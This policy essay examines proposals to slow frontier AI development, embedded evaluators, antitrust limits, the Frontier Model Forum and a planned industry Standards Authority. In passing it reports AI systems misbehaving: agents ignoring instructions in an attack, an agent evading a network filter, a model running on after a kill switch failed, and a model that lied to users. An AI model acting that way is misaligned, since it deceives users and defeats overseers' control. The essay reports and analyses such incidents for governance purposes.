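The employees' statement was also less of a staff revolt than it may seem. Sam Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Still, more than a thousand people signed a warning about their own employers' main product. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that each faced "intense competitive pressure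 not to unilaterally slow".

### Amodei's three steps

When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. Models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack, so studying those dangers in them was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in these ways, and researchers can learn from them. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well.

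He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which he urged every frontier developer to treat as if it had happened to them. He feared that a more capable group of agents, just as willing to ignore its instructions, could cause catastrophic damage.

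Amodei's first step is for each developer to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders with lasting, employee-like access. They would report incidents, check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step alone.

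In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei thinks regulation would work best because it also covers companies that refuse to cooperate. But passing laws takes time, so he wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

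The third step is an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, especially China's. The New Indian Express opinion piece *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, for which Amodei cites the SALT talks that limited US and Soviet nuclear missiles.

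The New Indian Express points out that nobody can tell from outside whether a data centre is training a more powerful model or suggesting recipes, whereas satellites can count missiles. In 1963, governments banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where they couldn't detect tests from a distance. If the same is true of AI, countries will be able to agree only to limit what they can observe, such as chips and electricity. Amodei concedes that companies might find ways around limits on inputs.

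The piece also describes a tension between slowing down and widening the American lead, which Amodei wants to do through controls on chip exports. It cites a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. In the model, greater fear of catastrophe stops the laggard from sprinting, but cutting its chip supply does not. On this account, Amodei should put less effort into chip controls and more into persuading Beijing of the danger, for instance by sharing data on incidents. A two-player model is a crude picture of the industry, but it does show that his plan assumes China won't stop.

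### Is AI already speeding up AI?

Amodei did not say how much faster AI was advancing. Five days after his essay, Anthropic published the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August.

This is a steep rise, but the measure has weaknesses. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. The number also describes who leads the work, which is different from how fast the whole company moves. A simple formula shows the gap:

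speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of research time that the work led by Claude used to take, and s is how many times faster Claude does it. If p is 26 percent and Claude is ten times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of about 1.31. Even if Claude did this work instantly, the factor would be only 1.35, and a year's progress would take about nine months. Research would double in speed only if Claude did half the work instantly.

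The formula leaves out the help Claude gives on work that people lead, so the true speed-up could be larger. It could also be smaller, because researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments to run, and if Claude gets the short tasks, 26 percent of tasks may account for much less than 26 percent of the time.

In its system card of 22 September, the day it released Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. This doesn't strictly contradict the phrase "drastically faster" in Amodei's essay, published ten days earlier. Progress at 1.5 times the old speed would produce a year's gains in eight months, which someone inside the company might well call drastic. A jump since the summer is also too recent to count as sustained, and Amodei was describing the whole industry. But most people who read only "drastically faster" would probably imagine a bigger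 change than the system card supports.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses a similar threshold, a doubling in the pace of research, to decide which models are "highly capable", and its commitments to delay apply only to those models. So Amodei was calling for a slowdown when his company's formal policy probably didn't require one. Either he was more alarmed than the evidence warranted, or Anthropic has set the threshold too high to be useful as a warning. The second seems more likely if he is right about the Hugging Face attack, because the agents there did damage without any doubling in the pace of research.

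Here a company's public statement was more alarming than the formal document, although people usually suspect such statements of being too calm. Anthropic has made the opposite error too. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi cites a letter in which the company told Congress that its models' break-ins were best explained by badly configured tests and were not evidence of misaligned goals, a claim it later backed away from. Companies write essays and letters to persuade, but in a system card they have to apply a definition, so either kind of document can be the more alarming one. When they differ, the system card is the better guide to what the company measured, but it can still miss dangers outside its definitions.

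### Who agreed and who objected

Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Altman endorsed pacing and the first step. Musk's reply committed him to nothing specific, though he also suggested that competitors test each other's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. According to Fladgate, this was the first time the heads of the four leading laboratories had publicly backed a slowdown. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she would invite the developers to discuss how the EU could help.

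Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. He has a point when the danger is to a company's own customers, who will leave if a product harms them. But some Meta employees signed the July letter, which described competitive pressure as discouraging a safe pace.

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips for training AI models, dismissed warnings of human extinction as unscientific and opposed new regulation. He also said a laboratory that can't contain its experiments should shut down. This is stricter than anything Amodei proposed, although Huang left it to each laboratory to decide whether it had lost control. A general slowdown could hurt Nvidia's sales more than the closure of one laboratory would.

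Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". He believed that whoever wins in AI wins altogether, and he asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In answer, The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued half a century ago that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. If Stigler is right, a request for rules is weak evidence that those rules would hurt the companies asking. That would undermine both Trump's objection and Amodei's claim to be acting against his own interest.

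The state-run newspaper China Daily objected that Amodei was writing the rules before saying who could join, and that a framework without China could hardly be global. Amodei also wants to stop China from catching up, which gives the Chinese government reason to doubt that the plan is only about safety.

Others thought Amodei had asked for far too little. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He read the September essay as a proposal to slow to 50, but he wanted the car to stop. Amodei rejects a full pause, so the two disagree about whether anyone can build such systems safely at all, and slowing development can't resolve that disagreement.

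### What the companies stopped

OpenAI had paused some of its work before Amodei wrote his essay. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

After an agent got past a network filter during training on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It set no end date and promised to resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Fladgate also reports that an automated kill switch failed the same day, and that a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

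On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In tests the model had proved adept at lying to users. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" and that the company had to balance persistence at a task against unauthorised behaviour. The decision is clear evidence of risk management, but weaker evidence that OpenAI will protect people who aren't its customers, because few businesses would pay for a model that lies to them.

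| Company and date | What it stopped | For how long | What it released around then |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning, and its largest planned run | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the large run | GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September |
| Anthropic, August | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September |
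| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | No end date given | GPT-6 Astra was already on the market |
| OpenAI, 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | GPT-6 Astra was already on the market |
| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next model, and the general release of some newer ones | At least six weeks for the training | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November |

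So both companies interrupted work but kept releasing products, which Amodei's definition of pacing allows. But outsiders will find it hard to tell a real slowdown from an ordinary schedule, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues about Anthropic's November delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training begins. The newsletter concedes that the schedule probably did change, since Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

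Tech Trenches also mentions a longer delay. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead by doing so. Anthropic did this before the calls to slow down together, and without an agreement with competitors. Investors don't seem to have minded the shorter delay much. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning that delay made the news, although an index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

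Anthropic plans to review its progress in January and extend the delay if it isn't satisfied, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. As an experiment, it has also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work.

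In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the voluntary 14-day wait hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities. Waiting 14 days for each would add at most 84 days, far less than the year or two that Amodei thinks would make a large difference. But Amodei also wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. Over six generations, that could add 360 to 540 days, which reaches the lower end of his range. The voluntary rule is therefore mostly a trial of the mechanism, and almost all of the safety benefit depends on a law that Congress has not passed.

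Critics also compare Anthropic's statements with its other spending. Thezvi repeats a list by Nathan Calvin that includes contracts for $500 billion of computing, an in-house chip design team and heavy investment in using AI to speed up research. Amodei countered with a list of costly decisions, including the Mythos delay, strict filtering of biological questions and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies. Both lists are accurate but incomplete, and together they show that Anthropic is accelerating its research while delaying some of its models.

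### Evaluators inside the companies

By the end of November, both Anthropic and OpenAI had given outside evaluators access, on quite different terms. At Anthropic, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about as much access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted material.

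This access is the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in this tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, was also at an early stage.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

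- Apollo Research examines whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR assesses alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce looks for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs after the main training.
- Goodfire studies the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish what it finds.

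These are serious questions, and the assessors are credible. But Altman had promised employee-like access, and Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance.

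*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's publication terms, which contain another limit. If an employee tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety test, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can't demand redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. These terms protect OpenAI against rumours, but they also give it some control over the evidence that insiders are best placed to provide.

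OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo's team of six will be at OpenAI for four months, so this looks more like a pilot than the permanent presence Amodei described. OpenAI also presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, and thezvi objects that this leaves out Altman's stronger pledge. In his later commentary on Amodei's second essay, thezvi concludes that neither company has delivered everything implied by employee-like access, though Anthropic has come closer.

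The comparison with bank supervisors also has a weakness, because supervisors work for a regulator that can punish the bank. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them. Reuters reported that before the terms were settled, both companies sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish. *The American Conservative* suggests that METR isn't independent, because one of its funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. The magazine gives no example of this connection changing a finding, and METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Still, an evaluator chosen by a regulator would be less exposed to the accusation.

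### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

A company can slow its research on its own, but competitors that agree to slow down together may break the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts could see such a pact as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. If the largest carmakers agreed to launch no new engine for two years, buyers would get worse cars for their money. ChatGPT subscribers could make the same complaint if an agreement delayed a new model.

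A good motive doesn't necessarily protect developers from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Courts could also reject the argument that competition makes AI unsafe. Existing laws, including the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, offer some protection, but Holland & Knight considers it only partial.

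Amodei knew of the antitrust problem and suggested that the government mediate between the companies or "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". How narrow the waiver would be depends on which conversations it covers. A waiver to compare tests for biological weapons would leave competition mostly intact. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reads the request as covering joint limits on the pace of development, which would directly restrict the competition that antitrust law protects. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before it began work on safety. He is right about steps like embedded evaluators, which each company can take alone, but he didn't explain how competitors could lawfully agree to limit the pace of development.

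Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation. He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", an attempt by the leading companies to protect themselves from new competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes a similar charge, arguing that only large, established companies could afford to comply with the rules.

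Amodei had already answered the general accusation in August. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and benefit smaller ones, often by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training budget. This is a good answer to the claim about compliance costs, and a limit that slowed only the leaders would even help challengers catch up. It is a weaker defense of a private agreement, because the companies would write the limits themselves and could choose the ones that hurt them least. A challenger that reached the frontier would then face rules designed by its rivals.

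On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in Northern California, on behalf of a proposed class of all paying users. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports their claim that the companies reached an illegal agreement, largely through the public exchange of 12 September, and that it would make their subscriptions less valuable. The article adds that the plaintiffs object to what they call the "shortcut" of collective restraint, but not to a company slowing down by itself, and that they trace the coordination back to the July letter.

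The suit had just begun when these reports appeared, and no court had decided whether it could proceed as a class action or whether any agreement existed. The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement, because Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support for an idea without naming a limit or a date in their replies. The letter is also difficult for the plaintiffs to use as evidence, because American law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for a policy, even one that would reduce competition. The suit could still discourage the companies from turning their general support for the idea into a commitment precise enough to check.

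The government could avoid most of this difficulty by ordering a slowdown itself, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring with each other. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes starting with a temporary ban on improving the capabilities of frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. To enforce it, the government could require developers to use all their computing power to run existing models. The companies would keep their income from current products, and inspectors would have something physical to monitor. But only an administration that believes in the danger would order a slowdown, and Trump had called the danger a hoax.

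## The Frontier Model Forum and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

As long as no government leads on AI safety rules, companies that want common rules have to write them themselves. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. It studies good practice, funds research and passes warnings between its members, but it can't make a company do anything. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a second joint body, to be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They want it to set standards for testing, incident reports and audits.

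### Who belongs to the Forum and who pays for it

Campus Technology (2023) reported that the founders invited other companies that developed and deployed frontier models, cared about the models' safety, and would share research and join common projects. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists more specific conditions. A member must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, disclose its guidelines for evaluating those risks, and support research by outsiders. It must also have safety reviews that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment" and commit to funding the Forum for at least three years.

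The condition on safety reviews goes further than the 2023 White House commitments, which included nothing about holding a model back. But a company can meet this condition without delaying a model, as long as a delay is possible. The criteria also don't specify what happens to a member that stops meeting them.

The Frontier Model Forum's technical requirement for membership is lower than the word "frontier" suggests. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely available for at least 12 months. A company can therefore meet the requirement while almost a year behind the leaders. The Forum chose this definition to admit more companies, yet by the end of 2025 it had only six members, the four founders plus Amazon and Meta. xAI's models would easily qualify, and it isn't clear whether the company chose not to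 join or didn't meet the safety requirements.

Each member has one employee on the board. Anthropic, for example, sends its head of global affairs, and OpenAI its head of national security policy. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, the founders also promised an advisory board with people from a "diversity of backgrounds", but its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists only the board of company employees. Executive director Chris Meserole runs the organisation. It is a business league under American tax law, the same category as a trade association, though it says it does not lobby.

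Members' fees pay for all of the Forum's work. The Forum reports operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. A copy of its 2024 tax return on Siviq, a website with data on non-profits, shows that it spent $1.03 million that year and kept the rest. Programmes made up 55 percent of spending in 2024 and 61 percent in 2025, and most of the remainder went on administration. The annual report doesn't give the number of staff, but this budget would pay for only a handful of experienced specialists.

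If the six members shared the Forum's 2025 revenue equally, each paid $500,000. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic takes in that much in about four minutes. The members also contribute their employees' time, so the comparison is slightly unfair. For example, biosafety experts from inside and outside the companies meet every two months. But the companies have not given the Forum the means to test their models itself.

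### What the Forum has produced

The Forum's output is mostly short briefs and longer technical reports on safety frameworks. The technical reports cover assessing a model's capabilities, defining risks and thresholds, reducing the risks, and using outside assessors. Meserole writes that the Forum played a key role in pioneering the frameworks. That is generous, since Anthropic published the first one two months after the Forum began, and OpenAI published its own the same year. The Forum more plausibly helped the companies that wrote theirs later.

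Two briefs from 2025 deal with biological weapons. In March the Forum proposed sorting the results of biosafety tests into three tiers: those that companies should publish, those that only trusted experts should see, and those that should stay private. In May it described an emerging agreement among companies on the level of biological knowledge at which a model needs further tests or stronger safeguards. A shared threshold would improve on the Seoul commitments, which let each company choose its own, but the brief is guidance that members are not required to follow.

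The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund started in late 2023. The four founding companies and philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, paid into it. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round of grants and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. Meserole puts the total at more than $10 million. The two rounds add up to somewhat less, perhaps because the Forum also funds some researchers directly.

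One of the grants helped the non-profit SecureBio build the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions, many with original photographs and microscope images, measure whether a model can help someone troubleshoot a failed virus experiment. Such questions test for danger better than textbook questions do, because a would-be attacker can find instructions more easily than an experienced colleague to explain why they failed. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. It had not released them by the end of 2025 because someone first had to check whether publishing them would be dangerous.

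An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, originally ran the fund. The institute announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Forum took over. The companies' own association now decides which researchers get money to look for dangers in the companies' models. This need not bias the grants, and the virology test could produce results that embarrass a member. But the Forum doesn't explain in its annual report how it keeps members out of the selection.

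### Passing on warnings

In March 2025, 20 months after the Forum began, its members signed an agreement to share information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds: flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards); threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model; and dangerous capabilities, including hacking and acting without human control.

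If one company finds a prompt that gets its model to explain how to make a virus more infectious, a similar prompt may well work on a rival's model. If the company shares the prompt confidentially, the others can test their own models and block it before somebody with bad intentions finds it. The company gives up little competitive advantage by sharing, because a flaw that its competitors also have doesn't win it customers.

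The Frontier Model Forum reported in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that members had shared safety protocols, collections of jailbreaks and information about flaws. It said this supported members' efforts to make models safer, and that it had used the material to develop test data and guidance for prompts that could serve either research or an attack. The update doesn't name any company that changed anything as a result.

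There is no public case of the Forum's work leading a member to delay a release, add a safeguard or lower a threshold. The virology test comes closest, since a developer could hold back a model that scores too high, but the Forum doesn't report that any member has done so. Such cases may exist without being public, because companies will admit flaws to each other only if they trust that nobody will publish them. The Forum could keep the details confidential and still publish totals, such as how many warnings it passed on in a year and how many led to a fix.

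The Hugging Face attack exposed two limits of the agreement. OpenAI couldn't share warning signs it had missed, and a warning might not have reached Hugging Face anyway, because Hugging Face didn't belong to the Forum. In February the Forum had planned to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. The Forum published a brief on incident reporting on 12 May, around the time OpenAI missed the first signs.

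### From a government body to a private one

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who was then running Google's AI work, proposed that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that he gave up that role in August, but still chairs Google DeepMind and plans to spend more time on policy. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes his view that the organisation's funding should "likely mostly come from industry", because it would need first-rate researchers and a lot of computing power.

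His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private body funded by its members and overseen by a government agency. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies had discussed a similar arrangement before Amodei called for a slowdown in September. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the work.

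The companies first wanted federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of the same reporting, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang. Both can be true, since that opposition may have influenced officials.

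The White House then told the three companies to find agreement within the industry before the government became involved. This gave the opponents something close to a veto, because if Meta and Nvidia objected to new oversight, there was no industry agreement and the government had a reason to do nothing.

On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to start by the end of the year or early in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* added that some of their representatives still hoped the government would have a role later.

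In early December the Authority still appeared to be only a plan. A news aggregator's report of a formal launch is unconfirmed. Most of what is known about the Authority's design comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, so the details may change.

### What the Authority is supposed to do

The reported plan has four main tasks:

- support outside organisations that test models before release
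- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- define what developers' earlier voluntary promises mean in practice
- decide what qualifications an independent auditor needs

The third task could matter most, because vague wording has made the earlier promises hard to check. If the Authority required, for example, a minimum number of hours of expert testing for biological weapons risks before every major release, outsiders could identify a company that had broken its promise. A common deadline for reporting incidents could help in the same way.

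Testing before release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins, though, so the incident rules would also have to cover models in training.

The planners have not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. The successor to the US AI Safety Institute, a federal office, already does some of this work, but it gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart has, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. For these reasons, some planners want the Authority to do additional tests.

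The planners have considered people from both parties as leaders. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden, were candidates for chief executive. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice was a candidate for chair. According to 李, the planners had not yet formally approached all the candidates.

The pool of experts is small, and two possible scientific advisers hold roles that could conflict with advising the Authority. Beth Barnes runs METR, which already examines Anthropic and OpenAI, so she would be advising a body that decides who is qualified to do such work. Paul Christiano advises the federal testing office and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both know the subject extremely well, but the Authority would need strict rules about when they had to step aside.

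### What FINRA has and the Authority would lack

FINRA's power comes from a 1938 act of Congress that allowed brokers to form self-regulating associations under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that oversees financial markets. Brokers set up FINRA's predecessor the following year. Almost every firm that trades shares for the public now has to belong to FINRA, which can fine, suspend or expel firms and ban individual brokers. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, including compensation for customers.

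The SEC supervises FINRA in turn. It approves most changes to FINRA's rules, inspects its work, and can overturn its penalties when a member appeals. FINRA's board must also have more members from outside the industry than from inside it. These checks make it harder for large firms to write rules that suit themselves or to punish a small competitor unfairly. SEC supervision also gives FINRA some protection from antitrust claims, which a private AI body would lack.

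| | FINRA | INPO (nuclear plants) | Planned Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do firms have to join? | Yes, if they deal with the public | No law requires it, but every US operator belongs | No law requires it, and the membership rules are undecided |
| What can it do to a member? | Fine, suspend or expel it | Give it a poor rating, and alert the regulator | Not set out |
| Does a government agency stand behind it? | The SEC supervises it | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the plants | No |
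| Who inspects? | FINRA's own examiners | INPO staff and experts from other plants | Outside testers, and perhaps the Authority itself |

Compulsory membership is the most important of these differences, because the other powers depend on it. A company facing an unwelcome order will compare two costs, and it will probably obey only if:

cost of obeying < cost of leaving

A broker that leaves FINRA has to stop dealing with the public, so it is better off obeying almost any FINRA order than leaving. An AI developer that left the Authority would face some bad press but could keep selling its models. The Authority also couldn't collect a fine from a member that would lose less by resigning than by paying.

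If the Authority asked Anthropic to delay a model by two months, obeying could cost the company about $1.2 billion a month, or roughly $14 billion over a year, at the growth rate in its filed accounts. Bad press alone may not outweigh that cost. Anthropic did accept a delay in November, but it chose that delay itself and could have ended it at any time.

Members could give the Authority some power by contract. For example, each might deposit a large sum that it would lose after a serious breach. But they would have to agree to this before anybody knew who would break the rules first, and the companies have announced no such arrangement.

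Even FINRA's powers don't guarantee that it finds fraud. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage repeatedly while he was running the largest Ponzi scheme in history. He ran the fraud through his investment advisory business, which FINRA did not regulate. An AI body that examined products for sale and ignored internal experiments would have a similar gap in its oversight.

### Why peer inspection worked in nuclear power

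INPO, the body that American utilities founded after Three Mile Island, shows that an industry can be strict with itself without FINRA's legal powers. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other utilities spends a couple of weeks at each plant, watching the operators work and examining the equipment, and then gives the plant a rating. INPO shares the ratings with the chief executives of the other utilities but not with the public.

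Reactors did become more reliable. In 1980 the average American reactor shut down unexpectedly about seven times, and by the late 1990s less than once a year. INPO can't take all the credit, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident, but people who know the industry generally think the inspections helped.

One reason is that the inspectors understood the work they were inspecting. Somebody who has run a control room can tell within days whether a crew is careless, even if its paperwork is in order. The secrecy also helped, because managers could admit mistakes without newspapers reporting them.

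The utilities also had little to lose by helping each other. Most sold electricity in their own region at prices that a state commission set, so a company could send an engineer to fix another's problems without losing customers. The insurer that the utilities jointly owned considered INPO's ratings when it set premiums. INPO could also go to the regulator if a plant refused to improve, so a utility that ignored INPO risked losing the right to run its plant.

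Fear of one another's accidents drove the nuclear utilities to work together. AI companies share that fear but have little else in common with the utilities. A researcher from OpenAI who inspected Anthropic's training runs would see methods worth billions of dollars to a competitor. Full-time inspectors from outside the industry, like METR's staff at Anthropic, avoid part of this problem. Inspectors also know less about what a safe AI laboratory looks like than nuclear engineers knew about a safe control room.

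The lack of a regulator is a bigger problem. INPO could keep its ratings secret because a public agency inspected the same plants and could shut them down. If the Authority also kept its findings secret, nobody outside the companies could act on them. An AI body without a regulator therefore has to publish more than INPO does, and its members may then tell it less.

### Is it better than nothing?

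The most obvious objection is that the companies would be judging themselves. Stan reports that Bill Gates considers self-regulation insufficient for AI. Industry funding alone doesn't settle whether the Authority would be independent, because brokers fund FINRA too. Who appoints the leaders, who can dismiss them, and whether a member can stop the Authority from publishing a bad result matter more. The companies have not publicly answered these questions. If they copied the Forum's board, where every seat belongs to a member's employee, the objection would be hard to rebut.

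Others worry about who is left out. Open-model developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can run and change them. 李 reports that the Authority isn't expected to assess Meta or many of the open-model developers in its first round, but might assess them once their models are capable enough. The Authority itself would set that threshold. Cohere's chief executive has accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and argues that the real dispute is over who writes the rules.

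He has an interest in saying so, and Cohere's own safety framework scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues graded. But the problem is real, because a rule that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model would be sensible for ChatGPT but impossible to follow for a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Exempting open models would leave a gap in safety, while applying the rule to them could ban them in practice. Either choice affects competition, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to three companies that mostly sell access to closed models.

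A person who took part in the Forum's work raised a third objection, telling The Information that companies and politicians sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new body without solving the problem. The Forum's record gives this view some support. The Forum has already published guidance on testing before release, incident reporting and outside assessors, which covers much of the Authority's reported programme. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are members and could adopt common rules on all three now. The Authority would add something new if it could find that a member had broken a rule and say so publicly.

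The best argument for the Authority is that the government currently can't do the job. The federal testing office lacks the money and staff, and it can't come close to matching salaries at AI companies. An industry body could pay for expertise and computing power, as Hassabis proposed. Its tests might also be better than those of a regulator that has to learn about each new model from the developer.

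The argument from speed is less certain. Companies can move fast when they want to. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors about nine weeks after Altman promised to admit them, while Australia doesn't expect to even introduce its AI law before 2027. But the Forum needed 20 months to agree on sharing warnings, which should have been one of the easier things for rivals to settle. A rule that costs members money would probably take longer.

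On balance, the Authority seems worth having if it publishes its findings and governments can use its work. Legislators often turn private technical standards into law, as they do with building codes, and they could use a good definition of adequate testing whoever wrote it. The danger is that they treat the Authority as a reason to delay legislation.

On 18 November, California's governor released proposals under which the state, rather than the companies, would set minimum standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Companies would need independent testing during training as well as before release, and the state could order them to shut down a model in an emergency. California has also passed a law creating a public register of AI auditors and setting standards for their independence. If the Authority certified auditors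 under looser standards, its certificate might be worth little in California.

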